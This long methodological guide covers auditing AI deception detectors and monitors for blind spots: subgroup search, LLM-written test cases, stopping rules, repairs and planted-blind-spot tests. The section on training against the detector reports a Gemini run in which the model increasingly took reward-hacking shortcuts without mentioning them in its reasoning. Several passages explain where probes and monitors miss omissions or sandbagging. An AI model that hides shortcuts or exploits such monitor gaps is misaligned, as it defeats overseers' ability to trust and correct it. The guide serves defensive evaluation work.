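A search for the largest violation ranks long responses, a broad group with a mild weakness, above omissions, where the detector fails almost completely. With a tolerance of 0.02, the omissions don't count as a violation. If the developer fixed most of the other misses among long responses, the detector would pass while still missing nearly all omissions. At this tolerance, a subgroup with less than about 2.1% of the target cases can't count as a violation even at zero recall, so weighting by size leaves out the narrow subgroups that a blind-spot audit is meant to find.

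Kearns and colleagues use the weighting because nobody can reliably estimate recall in a subgroup that hardly appears in the data. By their bounds, the number of cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.001 would expose a subgroup of about 0.1% with zero recall, but it would take about 400 times as many cases.

Oversampling avoids this problem for subcategories already on a list. Omissions made up one in six cases in the first sample of the worked audit, so their violation was 0.12. For unlisted subgroups, the auditor can rank the search results by recall gap as well as by violation, and require a minimum number of cases, such as ten, instead of a minimum share. This will produce more false leads, which the auditor can test on fresh cases.

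### Why no search can guarantee to find the worst subgroup

Finding the subgroup with the largest violation is a classification problem. Each missed case gets 0.952 points, the detector's overall recall, and each caught case gets 0.952 − 1, or −0.048. If a subgroup's recall is below average, its violation is the sum of its points divided by the 1,000 cases. For omissions, this is (19 × 0.952 − 1 × 0.048) / 1,000, or 0.0180. The worst subgroup is therefore the one defined by the rule that best separates missed cases from caught ones under this scoring.

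Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm receives labelled examples and a class of rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels better than a coin flip by a given margin, the algorithm must find a rule that also beats a coin flip, though perhaps by less. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to predict every label correctly. The proof covers classifiers that flag half of the cases. For these, a subgroup with violation γ provides a rule that predicts the classifier's verdicts with at least 50% + γ accuracy. Conversely, a rule with that accuracy identifies a subgroup with a violation of at least γ/2.

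Weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes/no properties or linear rules. So under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the auditing problem for every data distribution. Computation is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data needed. Although 30 yes/no properties define over a billion combinations, the number of cases needed to estimate the classifier's behaviour in all of them to a fixed accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of properties.

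This matters little for a small audit. A grid of four axes with five values each has only 1,295 subgroups if each axis is either fixed at one value or left open, and a laptop can check them all. With hundreds of properties or an embedding, the auditor has to use ordinary learning methods, such as regression or decision trees. These often work well in practice, but a failing subgroup may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

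Kearns and colleagues also use auditing to train classifiers, through a game between two players. The Learner chooses a classifier to minimise its errors plus a penalty for unfairness. The Auditor then finds the subgroup with the largest violation and puts the whole penalty on it. The Learner adjusts to the penalties so far, and the process repeats. If both players can solve their learning problems, the average of their choices approaches an equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds. The result is a random mixture of classifiers that is nearly as accurate as any mixture meeting the fairness limits. Without the error term, the Learner could avoid the penalty by giving every case the same label, since this leaves no gaps between subgroups. Auditing a finished detector involves only the Auditor's step, carried out once.

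The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports experiments in which common fairness methods often equalised results on single attributes but left large gaps for combinations of them. The experiments concerned predictions about people, but they are a reason to test combinations in detectors too.

### Fitting a second model to the detector's errors

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, offer a more practical algorithm. They call a predictor *f* multiaccurate for a class of functions if every function *c* in the class satisfies

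E[*c*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *y*(*x*))] ≤ α

Here *x* is a case, *y* is its true label (0 or 1), *f*(*x*) is the predictor's score between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all cases. The residual is *f*(*x*) − *y*(*x*). If *c* is −1 inside a subgroup and 0 outside it, the condition limits how far the scores there can fall below the true labels on average. The auditor trains a simple model to predict the residual instead of checking every *c* in turn, then tests whether the predictions still correlate with the residual on held-out cases. If they do, the model has found a region where the predictor makes systematic errors.

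To look for blind spots, an auditor can apply the method to target cases alone:

1. Split the confirmed target cases at random into two halves, keeping paraphrases of the same base case together.
2. Describe each case by its recorded properties, an embedding or both.
3. On the first half, fit a small decision tree or a ridge regression (a linear model that keeps its weights small) to predict which cases the detector missed.
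4. On the second half, compare recall where the model predicts misses with recall everywhere else.
5. Read the cases with the highest and lowest predicted chances of a miss, write a description of the difference, and measure recall on fresh cases that fit it.

In the running example, each half would have 500 deceptive responses and about 24 misses. A tree trained for accuracy could predict that the detector catches everything and be right 95% of the time, so misses need extra weight in training. Suppose the weighted tree marks 30 responses in the held-out second half as likely misses, and the detector missed 11 of them. Recall is then 63% in the marked group (95% interval 46% to 78%) and 97% among the other 470. The difference is clearly real, although the marked group mixes omissions with responses the detector handles well. The comparison needs held-out data because a deep enough tree can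 isolate every miss in its own training data.

Kim and colleagues tested their auditor on a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces. On a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour, the model's error was 9.9% overall, 39.8% for dark-skinned women and 0% for light-skinned men. The auditor had no information about anyone's gender or skin colour. In the first round, the three photographs it scored highest were all of women, and those it scored lowest were of men in suits, which suggests that the model relied on suits to recognise men. The researchers then corrected the model once and fitted a new auditor, whose highest-scoring photographs were all of dark-skinned women. A few photographs are weak evidence for describing a failing subgroup, so someone auditing a detector should read many more cases.

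The choice of representation mattered somewhat, as in slice discovery. When the auditor used features from a network trained only to reconstruct faces, the corrected model's error for dark-skinned women was 12.5%. With features from the gender model's last two layers, it was 13.6% for one layer and 17.0% for the other.

It is less clear that this method can find a subgroup as small as 2%. In another of Kim and colleagues' datasets, the corrections reduced the error for black women, who made up 2.1% of the photographs, from 20.4% to 8.2%. But the auditor only had to find women in general, who made up 21% of the photographs and had an even higher original error of 23.1%. In the running example, the tree would have about ten missed omissions to learn from.

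The method's guarantee also weakens as the subgroup shrinks. Kim and colleagues show that the error rate in a subgroup with share *s* is at most 2(α + τ)/*s*, where τ measures how imperfectly the class of functions captures the true labels there. For a 2% subgroup, α + τ must be 0.002 or less to guarantee an error rate below about 20%. At 0.01, the bound rises to 100%.

### Having a language model write the cases

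An auditor model, like slice discovery, can learn only from misses that someone has already collected. If no one has collected misses of a certain kind, a language model can write new cases.

Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced this approach with a tool called AdaTest. The user starts with a few tests on a topic, and a language model (originally GPT-3) writes many similar ones. AdaTest runs these on the system under test and shows the user those that fail or nearly fail. The user throws out invalid tests and sorts the rest into topics and subtopics, and the model uses the sorted tests as examples for the next round. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool based on templates. Twenty-four people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that the Perspective filter flagged as toxic, and they found about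 ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote the statements themselves.

Later tools divided the work differently. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) turned experts' testing strategies into reusable prompts. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), by Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, presents a tool for image models in which the user describes a group in words and the tool retrieves matching pictures for the user to label. This approach suits a blind-spot audit well because the group has a description from the start.

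The number of failures found per minute measures how productive the search is, and it can be high even when the system rarely fails. In an earlier set of tests on two of the same topics, the sentiment classifier that the experts examined had error rates of only 4% and 0%.

Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, applied a similar loop to a probe. The probe reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and flags high-stakes conversations, those that could lead to serious harm or large benefits. Its AUROC on held-out datasets was 0.91. One language model wrote high-stakes conversations that it expected the probe to miss, and another judged whether they really were high-stakes. The first model saw the results before writing the next batch.

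| Model writing the cases | Missed, first batch | Missed, second half of the batches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% |

The probe was the same in every row, so the figures show how well each writer learned from feedback. They don't measure the probe's miss rate on ordinary traffic. Even the first batch is a biased sample, because the writer was already trying to produce misses. It was probably also small, since the first-batch figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 conversations. GPT-5's 8% would then be two misses.

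After each run, the writer summarised which strategies had worked, and some summaries named recognisable kinds of conversation. Blandfort and Graham checked several of these patterns against the results of the same runs. The checks confirmed that the detector missed some conversations of these kinds, but they didn't estimate its recall on new ones, so each pattern is only a candidate blind spot.

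The judge's mistakes matter more in a search than in an ordinary test because the search produces more cases like the misses it records. Blandfort and Graham's judge rated a user's trouble updating the mailing address on an investment account as high-stakes, and they disagreed. If a detector correctly ignores such a case, the search records a miss. If a batch contains 30 real misses and 20 harmless cases that the judge wrongly marked as targets and the detector correctly ignored, 40% of the apparent misses are label errors. People should therefore check the misses before the search uses them, and compare their own labels with the judge's on some caught cases. They should also understand the subject. When AdaTest's users wrote statements on behalf of the opposite political side, other raters confirmed them as realistic only half as often as statements the users wrote for their own side.

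### From generated misses to a recall estimate

These experiments suggest the following procedure for a detector:

1. A language model proposes subcategories from the detector's written policy, the axes of the test grid and earlier misses, each with a description of one or two sentences.
2. The model writes about ten cases for each description, without seeing the detector's verdicts.
3. A person or an unrelated model checks that each case is a true target and fits its description.
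4. The auditor runs the detector and spends most of the next batch on subcategories with low recall, while reserving some of it for those with few cases so far.
5. For each suspected blind spot, the auditor freezes the description and runs the detector on fresh target cases and look-alikes from another writer, as for a slice. Only the fresh cases count towards the reported recall.

The fourth step needs a rule for dividing the effort. Huang and colleagues, whose ProbeLLM system searches for questions that language models answer wrongly, use a standard formula that adds a bonus for uncertainty to the failure rate. Applied to subcategories, it would be

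priority = observed miss rate + β × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of cases tested so far, *n* is the number in this subcategory, and β sets the weight of the bonus. With *N* = 200 and β = 0.5, a subcategory with 12 misses in 30 cases has a priority of 0.61, while one with a single miss in five cases has 0.71. The next cases therefore go to the less tested subcategory, even though its observed miss rate is half as high.

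ProbeLLM also uses nearby successes to describe a group of failures. It gives a language model a few typical failures and some at the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. Such pairs might show, for example, that a detector catches an omission whenever the user asks directly about the missing fact, so the description should cover only omissions of facts the user didn't ask about directly.

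A search can easily keep returning variations on one theme. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) avoids this by filling a grid of predefined categories, and an audit can do the same so that every listed subcategory gets some cases. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a language model across six categories of threat and found that whole categories went unexplored without a coverage requirement. A grid can't reveal a property missing from its axes. ProbeLLM partly makes up for this by periodically grouping the questions it has tried and prompting for a topic unlike any of them, though a new topic doesn't necessarily bring in a new mechanism, such as omission.

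A language model will also report problems in a system that has none. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model that could only query a medical predictor found nearly every flaw the researchers had planted. But it listed about ten problems per run on flawed predictors and even more on a clean one, and most of them failed a check fixed in advance. Most of the problems that failed were real but small effects, which suggests setting a minimum recall gap before the search begins. A script written for the task also found nearly every planted flaw, so a language model may add little to a systematic scan when the properties are already recorded.

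### When to stop searching

An auditor can always generate another batch, so the search needs a stopping rule. One comes from a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes it, the probability that the next draw will be something new is about equal to the share of draws so far whose result has appeared exactly once.

If an auditor has sorted 200 confirmed misses by type and 12 of them are each the only one of its type, the chance that the next miss will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. This estimate treats a miss picked at random from the 200 as if it were the next one, and the chance that its type doesn't occur among the other 199 is 12/200.

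This is the chance that the next miss will be of a new type. The chance that the next deceptive response will be a miss of a new type is much lower. If the detector misses 4.8% of deceptive responses, that chance is 0.06 × 0.048, or about 0.3%. At a 4.8% miss rate, collecting 200 misses takes about 4,200 confirmed deceptive responses.

The estimate is also rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's mean squared error is at most 0.6179/*n*, which for 200 misses means a typical error of up to 5.6 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a bound that guarantees only, with 95% confidence, that the true value is within 36 points of the estimate, so the chance of a new type could be as high as 42%. Narrowing that margin to five points would take over 10,000 misses.

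The result also depends on how finely the auditor sorts the misses. Merging similar types reduces the number of types that occur only once, so the auditor should write the sorting rules before counting. A practical rule is to treat two misses as the same type if the same repair should fix both.

The calculation assumes that the misses are independent draws from the same source as future ones. Adaptive search breaks this assumption because it produces more of what it has already found. Suppose the auditor's search adds 800 misses to the original 200, all from five types already seen several times. Only 12 of the 1,000 misses are still the only one of their type, so the estimate falls from 6% to 1.2%, although the search has added no information about the other types. A search that rewards novelty can bias the estimate upwards instead.

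Software testers face the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed a system large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and uses estimators from ecology to predict how much remains undiscovered. Fuzzers that learn from earlier results bias these estimates. In one example, the bias was obvious during the first 48 hours but shrank over time.

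The auditor can avoid the bias by calculating the estimate only from a separate random sample, taken from real traffic or from a generator that gets no feedback. Real traffic is better, because a fixed generator only shows how many new types that generator is likely to produce. The searched cases are still useful for finding blind spots. Separate estimates for each source can also show where to look next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) tracks each source's chance of producing a new discovery in this way. If 12 of 200 misses from a generator are each the only example of their type, compared with 9 of 40 from human experts, the next cases should probably come from the experts.

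Checking the estimate after every batch and stopping as soon as it looks low enough causes another error, because the auditor will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) derives an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester looks. The method works like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that each test still has at least a 1% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. The odds give the gambler no advantage if the claim is true. At the largest stake, each test without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and a new kind of failure cuts it to 1% of its value. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so reaching $20 rejects the claim with 95% confidence. That takes 302 tests in a row without a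 new kind of failure. The full method spreads the money over many stakes and starting times, so that discoveries early in testing don't permanently wipe out the gambler's money.

On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and even tighter than a Good-Turing bound valid for only a single check. Li and colleagues extend the method to cheap labels from a language model, combined with some reliable ones. They also extend it to tasks sampled differently from those in deployment, as long as the difference is known, as it is when an auditor draws 30% of the cases from a rare category. But when a language model rewrites cases in response to a detector's verdicts, nobody knows how likely each case would have been in real traffic, so the auditor still needs a separate random sample.

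How low the chance of finding a new type should be before sampling stops depends on the value of finding one. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) suggests stopping when the expected gain from new types falls below the cost of another sample. If confirming and testing one deceptive response costs $2 and the chance that it reveals a new type is 0.3%, finding a new type costs about $700 on average. That is cheap if the type could be as serious as the blind spot on omissions, but this average gives no upper limit on how harmful the remaining types might be.

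## Finding the cause of a confirmed blind spot and repairing it

Blind spots can have different causes, and the repair for one cause may do nothing for another. For instance, more training examples won't help a monitor that never sees the fact it needs. Each possible cause has a fairly simple test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy excludes the case | Add a rule that covers it and run the same cases again | Recall rises |
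| The threshold is too strict for this subcategory | Lower it in small steps | Recall rises much faster than false alarms |
| The detector's input lacks the information | For a monitor, give a person exactly the same input; for a probe, train a new probe on the missed cases | The person or the new probe fails too |
| The detector relies on a surface shortcut | Add the suspected cue to missed cases and remove it from caught ones | The verdicts change |
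| The training data lack such cases | Retrain with some added | Recall rises on new cases |
| Someone inserted the gap | Inspect the training labels for this subcategory | Target cases carry the label "harmless" |

The first two tests take little enough effort to run on every blind spot. More than one test can be positive for the same blind spot, as happened with the attention probe that missed long cyberattacks. Every test needs look-alikes as well as target cases, and the developer should set aside other cases for judging the repair.

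### Lowering the threshold

Suppose two detectors each catch 5% of omissions at a threshold that flags 2% of honest responses. Lowering the threshold affects them very differently.

| Honest responses flagged | Omissions caught by detector A | Omissions caught by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 62% | 7% |
| 5% | 91% | 11% |
| 20% | 99% | 31% |

Detector A scores most omissions just below the threshold, so the threshold is the problem. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* behaved like Detector A. Detector B barely distinguishes omissions from honest responses, so lowering its threshold mostly makes it flag more responses of every kind.

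Even for detector A, lowering the threshold may be a bad repair. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and two of those 100 are omissions. Raising the false positive rate from 2% to 5% would add about 3,000 false alarms and catch fewer than two more omissions, plus at most a few more deceptions of other kinds.

Changing the threshold can't fix a probe that ranks the missed cases below honest ones. One probe did this with denials of hazardous knowledge, where its AUROC was 0.14. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.86 on the same cases, so the activations it reads do differ between the two groups, but the probe combines them in the wrong way for this kind of lie.

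### Training a new probe on the missed cases

When the threshold isn't the cause, the developer can train a new probe on part of the missed subcategory and test it on the rest. If the new probe detects the held-out examples well, the activations contain usable information and the old probe uses the wrong direction. Natarajan and colleagues did this for each of their ten datasets, training on 80% of the responses and testing on the other 20%. The new probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, far above the standard probe's average.

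Some of those test sets were tiny. The smallest dataset has 54 responses, which leaves about 11 for testing. If these split into five of one kind and six of the other, there are 30 pairs to rank, and one misordered pair would lower the AUROC by 0.033. A score of 0.993 or more on such a set must therefore be a perfect 1.0, which a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 could easily achieve.

A new probe can also succeed by learning the dataset's phrasing. To prevent this, the developer should keep all versions of a base case on the same side of the train/test split and make sure that wording alone doesn't separate the cases. The best check is to test the new probe on omissions by a different writer in a different format.

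In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Yoo and Skapars look more closely at what "the wrong direction" means. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a probe on the role-playing responses from the Apollo study and tested it on the insider-trading and sandbagging responses. They then found the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most (the principal components) and trained new probes using only some of them.

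| Probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, about 15 directions chosen using labels from the test domain | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test domain, all 100 directions | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the information was present. The third row is more surprising because its probes learned their weights from role-playing alone and still came close to the results in the last row. They did better than the first probe by leaving out most of the directions it used. Only one of the 15 directions that an ordinary role-playing probe weighted most heavily was selected for insider-trading reports, and only one for sandbagging. Several of the heavily weighted directions seemed to track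 surface features, such as an explicit "no" or a stock phrase of denial.

Anyone with the labels used in the third row could train a probe on them directly and do slightly better, so that row isn't a practical repair. The second row's method needs no examples from the missed subcategory. For each direction, a language model read the eight role-playing examples at each end, described the contrast and rated how likely that contrast was to help detect deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the directions that got the top rating twice. This closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging, so it is a partial repair at best. They tested it on one layer of one model, with one training set.

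Two probes can also be compared directly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on different kinds of truth and lying and calculated the similarity of each pair, weighting directions by how much the test activations vary along them. With *w* and *v* for the two probes' weights and Σ for the covariance of the test activations, the similarity is

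*w*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w* × *v*ᵀΣ*v*)

This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test cases. It explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A developer who already has probes for several subcategories can therefore see where the general probe is likely to fail by correlating its scores with theirs, without labelling the test cases.

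### When the new probe fails too

A failed probe shows only that this probe couldn't detect the information at this layer, at these tokens and with this much training data. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.530 at the last prompt token, barely better than guessing. On the response tokens, it was 0.934. Testing only the last prompt token would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model's activations don't reveal spontaneous deception.

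The developer should try several layers, token positions and ways of combining tokens, since averaging over a very long text can hide a short signal. Training on 50, 100 and 200 cases shows whether more data would help. If AUROC is still rising at 200, it is too early to give up. Trying many settings makes it likely that one will look good by luck, so the developer should test the final choice on separate held-out cases.

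If no repair works, the model may not represent the property. A model that did not represent a fact as important can omit it without any trace of intent (and arguably without deceiving anyone). The remaining option is to change the detector's input. A monitor that misses omissions in agents' reports, for example, would need the test logs along with the report. To check whether that is enough, a person can try to tell omissions from honest reports using the same material.

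### Changing a monitor's instructions

A prompted monitor may fail to look for a problem it could recognise. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from finance. A backtest measures how a trading strategy would have performed on past data, and it can mislead if information from the future leaks into it. The researchers built 48 flawed backtests, six for each of eight kinds of flaw, and matched each with a sound one that differed in a single detail. They then asked language models to find the flaws.

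One of the eight flaws was full-sample preprocessing, in which someone prepares the data using the whole period, including days that the strategy could not yet have seen. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Prompt | Form | Full-sample preprocessing found | All flaws found | Sound backtests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Prose | 0/6 | 39/48 | 18/48 |
| Open | Code | 1/6 | 35/48 | 45/48 |
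| Lists the eight flaws | Prose | 6/6 | 48/48 | 1/48 |
| Lists the eight flaws | Code | 6/6 | 48/48 | 10/48 |
| Also warns that sound backtests are common | Prose | 6/6 | 48/48 | 0/48 |
| Also warns that sound backtests are common | Code | 6/6 | 48/48 | 0/48 |

Recall rose and false alarms fell with the list, so it did more than make the model flag more readily. The model could evidently detect the flaw once the prompt named it.

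With only six cases, the 95% interval for 0 out of 6 runs up to 39%, and the one for 6 out of 6 starts at 61%. This class was also picked out after the results were in, as the worst of the eight. The code results point the same way, but they come from the same items. Part of the gain may be due to the scoring, which matches words, since the list gives the model words that the scorer counts. Every flaw in the test was on the list, so the study can't show whether a list makes a model overlook flaws that aren't on it. A safety team that adds "omission" to a monitor's prompt would also need to check for that effect.

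A prompt that works better for one model may work poorly for another. With the list and the warning, GPT-4o mini also found every flaw in the code but flagged 38 of the 48 sound backtests. Small changes to the prompt also matter. When Ulesov and colleagues told DeepSeek that it was a "risk manager" instead of an auditor, it flagged six sound backtests and missed two flawed ones.

### Choosing a repair

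Changing the prompt or policy is the easiest repair, and the first to try for any detector that follows written instructions. It isn't an option for a probe or an ordinary classifier, because neither takes instructions.

New training data is the natural repair when the old data lacked the subcategory. Ying and colleagues tested this on lies told to please a user. They asked Llama 3.3 70B a science question, asked again after a supposed expert had suggested a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. Probes trained on simple true and false statements almost entirely failed to detect these lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best individual probe. Moustafa and colleagues found that mixtures don't always work so well. The difference may be that Ying and colleagues' mixture included examples from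 every dataset in the test. If so, a developer needs examples of the missed subcategory itself, not just a wider variety of other examples.

A separate threshold suits a case like detector A, provided the product can identify the subcategory before it scores the response. Polish text, very long prompts and coding agents' reports are easy to identify. The product cannot identify omissions in general, because doing so would require the detector that is missing. A developer could still use a lower threshold for coding agents' reports, where omissions are likely to be most common or most harmful, and accept extra false alarms only there.

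The last option is a second, specialised detector that runs alongside the first. It leaves the original detector's weights alone, so it can't damage what already works, but its false alarms add to the total.

### The false-positive budget

If a response counts as flagged when any one of several detectors flags it, the combined false-positive rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates:

*f* ≤ *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₖ

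Ten detectors with false-alarm rates of 0.1% each therefore flag at most 1% of harmless responses. The total is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%, if their false alarms are independent, and 0.1% if all ten flag the same harmless responses. The 1% limit holds however the false alarms overlap, but only for traffic like that used to measure the individual rates. It also applies to one response at a time, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a whole agent run can be much higher.

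To show with 95% confidence that one detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 harmless responses with no false alarms. Measuring the detectors' combined false-alarm rate directly is easier, and it accounts for any overlap between their false alarms.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialised probes but did not test a combination. The scores of the six probes in their tightest cluster had an average correlation of about 0.85. Running all six would probably use less of the budget than the sum of what each uses alone, but they would also catch mostly the same responses. The probe for counterfeit evidence, which belonged to no cluster, would be a more useful addition.

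Suppose the developer in the running example wants to keep the total at 2%, with 1.8% for the general detector and 0.2% for a new omission detector that catches 60% of omissions at that setting. Omissions are 2% of deceptions, so raising their recall from 5% to 60% adds 1.1 points to overall recall. But the general detector now has a stricter threshold, so it catches fewer of the common kinds. If that loses more than about 1.1 points, overall recall falls even though worst-subcategory recall has improved greatly. The extra probes in *AgentDecept* probably made detection worse for the same reason. Whether to accept lower overall recall depends on how harmful omissions are and how easily a model could switch to them.

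### How a repair can fail

A repaired detector may have learned only the examples used to repair it. If one language model wrote all the new omissions, the detector could learn how that model usually avoids mentioning a problem and still miss omissions worded differently. Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors had a similar problem with kinds of lie that were absent from their training data.

A repaired detector may also have become worse at something else. Retraining changes the scores of every case, and a new policy can draw the detector's attention away from subjects the policy doesn't mention. Someone who tested Llama Guard 4 only for its intended improvements would have missed its collapse on GDPR violations, although that collapse wasn't the side effect of a single repair, because Llama Guard 4 differs from Llama Guard 2 in many ways.

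Finally, choosing between versions of a repair by their scores on a test set makes the winner's score too high on average, even if the developer never trains on that set. Suppose ten versions all have a true recall of 80% on omissions, and the developer tests each on the same 100 cases and keeps the best. If their errors are independent, the winner's measured recall will average about 86%. Similar detectors make overlapping errors, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. The developer should divide the available omissions by base case into one set for training, one for comparing versions and one that stays unused until the choice is final.

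### Training the watched model on the detector's signal

Instead of repairing the detector, a company might train the watched model to stop doing what the detector flags, but a training run at Google shows the danger. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google unintentionally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning during the run. Reward hacking means earning a good grade without properly doing the task.

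Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that vocabulary about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

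If a monitor read the reasoning and caught every shortcut the model mentioned, but no others, its recall would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6% without any change to the monitor. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as their signs did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The monitor would have raised about 10% fewer alarms, so the company could have believed that the model was improving.

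In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

Silent shortcuts are a describable subcategory, so training had widened a blind spot in any monitor that relies on written reasoning. The same could happen to a probe if its score became part of the reward. Ordinary training can also shift what a probe reads. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual statements and tested them on lies told to please a user. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, before chatbot training, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A company that uses one detector in training should check the results with another that it has kept out of training, preferably one that reads something different.

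### The re-test after each repair

Testing a repair requires fresh cases from the repaired subcategory, look-alikes of those cases, and a rerun of all the other subcategories at the new settings. Some additional tests are specific to the repair.

| Repair | What else to test |
|---|---|
| New training data | Cases from a writer, format and setting absent from the new data |
| Separate threshold | Harmless cases that get the lower threshold, and target cases that the product sorts into the wrong group |
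| Second detector | The combined false-positive rate on ordinary traffic |
| New prompt or policy | Problems that the new text doesn't mention, with every model that will run it |
| Further training of the watched model | All subcategories again, with new responses from the changed model |

Suppose the developer in the running example retrains the detector on 500 new omissions, all from coding agents' reports, and resets the threshold to flag 2% of ordinary honest responses. The results (invented, like the rest of the example) might look like this:

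| Cases | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 omissions from the original audit | 6% | 97% |
| 200 fresh omissions in coding agents' reports | 5% | 92% |
| 200 fresh omissions in emails and chats | 5% | 41% |
| 200 honest look-alikes for omission | 3% | 8% |
| 200 evasive answers | 90% | 78% |

The first row is weak evidence for the repair, because the developer studied those cases while designing it. The second and third rows show that the repair works for coding agents' reports but the detector still misses most omissions elsewhere.

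Recall on evasion has dropped below the floor of 80%. Both versions ran on the same 200 evasive answers, so the developer can count the verdicts that changed. The new version missed 30 answers that the old one had caught and caught 6 that the old one had missed. If recall had not changed, gains and losses would be about equal, and the difference between them would have a standard error of √(30 + 6) = 6. The difference is 24, or four standard errors, so the loss is real. The developer now needs to add omissions from emails and chats, and more examples of evasion, to the training data. The next version will also need a new set of omissions for its re-test, since these results will have guided its design.

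## Testing the audit with planted blind spots

After enough repairs and re-tests, an audit will find nothing. That is reassuring only if the audit would have found a blind spot had there been one. Auditors can check this by running the same audit on test detectors in which someone else has planted blind spots. The share of planted blind spots they find is the audit's sensitivity, which is equivalent to a detector's recall.

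### Planting the blind spots

A separate team does the planting, so that the auditors don't know what to look for.

1. The planters choose subcategories that the auditors haven't seen, some common and some rare, including a few that don't fit the axes of the auditors' grid.
2. For each subcategory, they train a detector by the usual recipe, but first remove that subcategory's cases from the training data or label them harmless.
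3. They train sound detectors too, after removing or relabelling the same number of cases at random, so that overall quality doesn't give the planted ones away.
4. They measure every detector on fresh cases to confirm that the planted ones fail in the chosen subcategory and not elsewhere.
5. They give the detectors random names, then write down the key and the rules for what counts as a find.
6. The auditors run their normal audit on each detector, with their normal budget, and describe every blind spot they find.
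7. The planters compare the descriptions with the key. They record finds by the size of the blind spot (its share of target cases) and its depth (how far recall has fallen), and they record false alarms.

The fourth step is necessary because planting often fails. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, trained classifiers to recognise whether a computer-drawn picture contained a square. In all 50 attempts, leaving a subcategory out of the training data failed to produce the intended blind spots, because the classifiers still handled the missing pictures well. Mislabelling every picture in the subcategory worked each time. Mislabelling half of them worked in 36 of the 50 attempts, and mislabelling 30% worked in only five. Leaving examples out may work better for some text detectors, since one of Google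 DeepMind's probes missed most long cyberattacks after training without long prompts.

The rules need a threshold for how closely a description must match the planted subcategory. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, divided the number of cases in both the reported and the planted group by the number in at least one of them, and required a result of at least 0.5. If a planted subcategory has 100 test cases and the auditors' description fits 120 cases, including 80 of the planted ones, the result is 80/140, or 0.57, and the description counts as a find.

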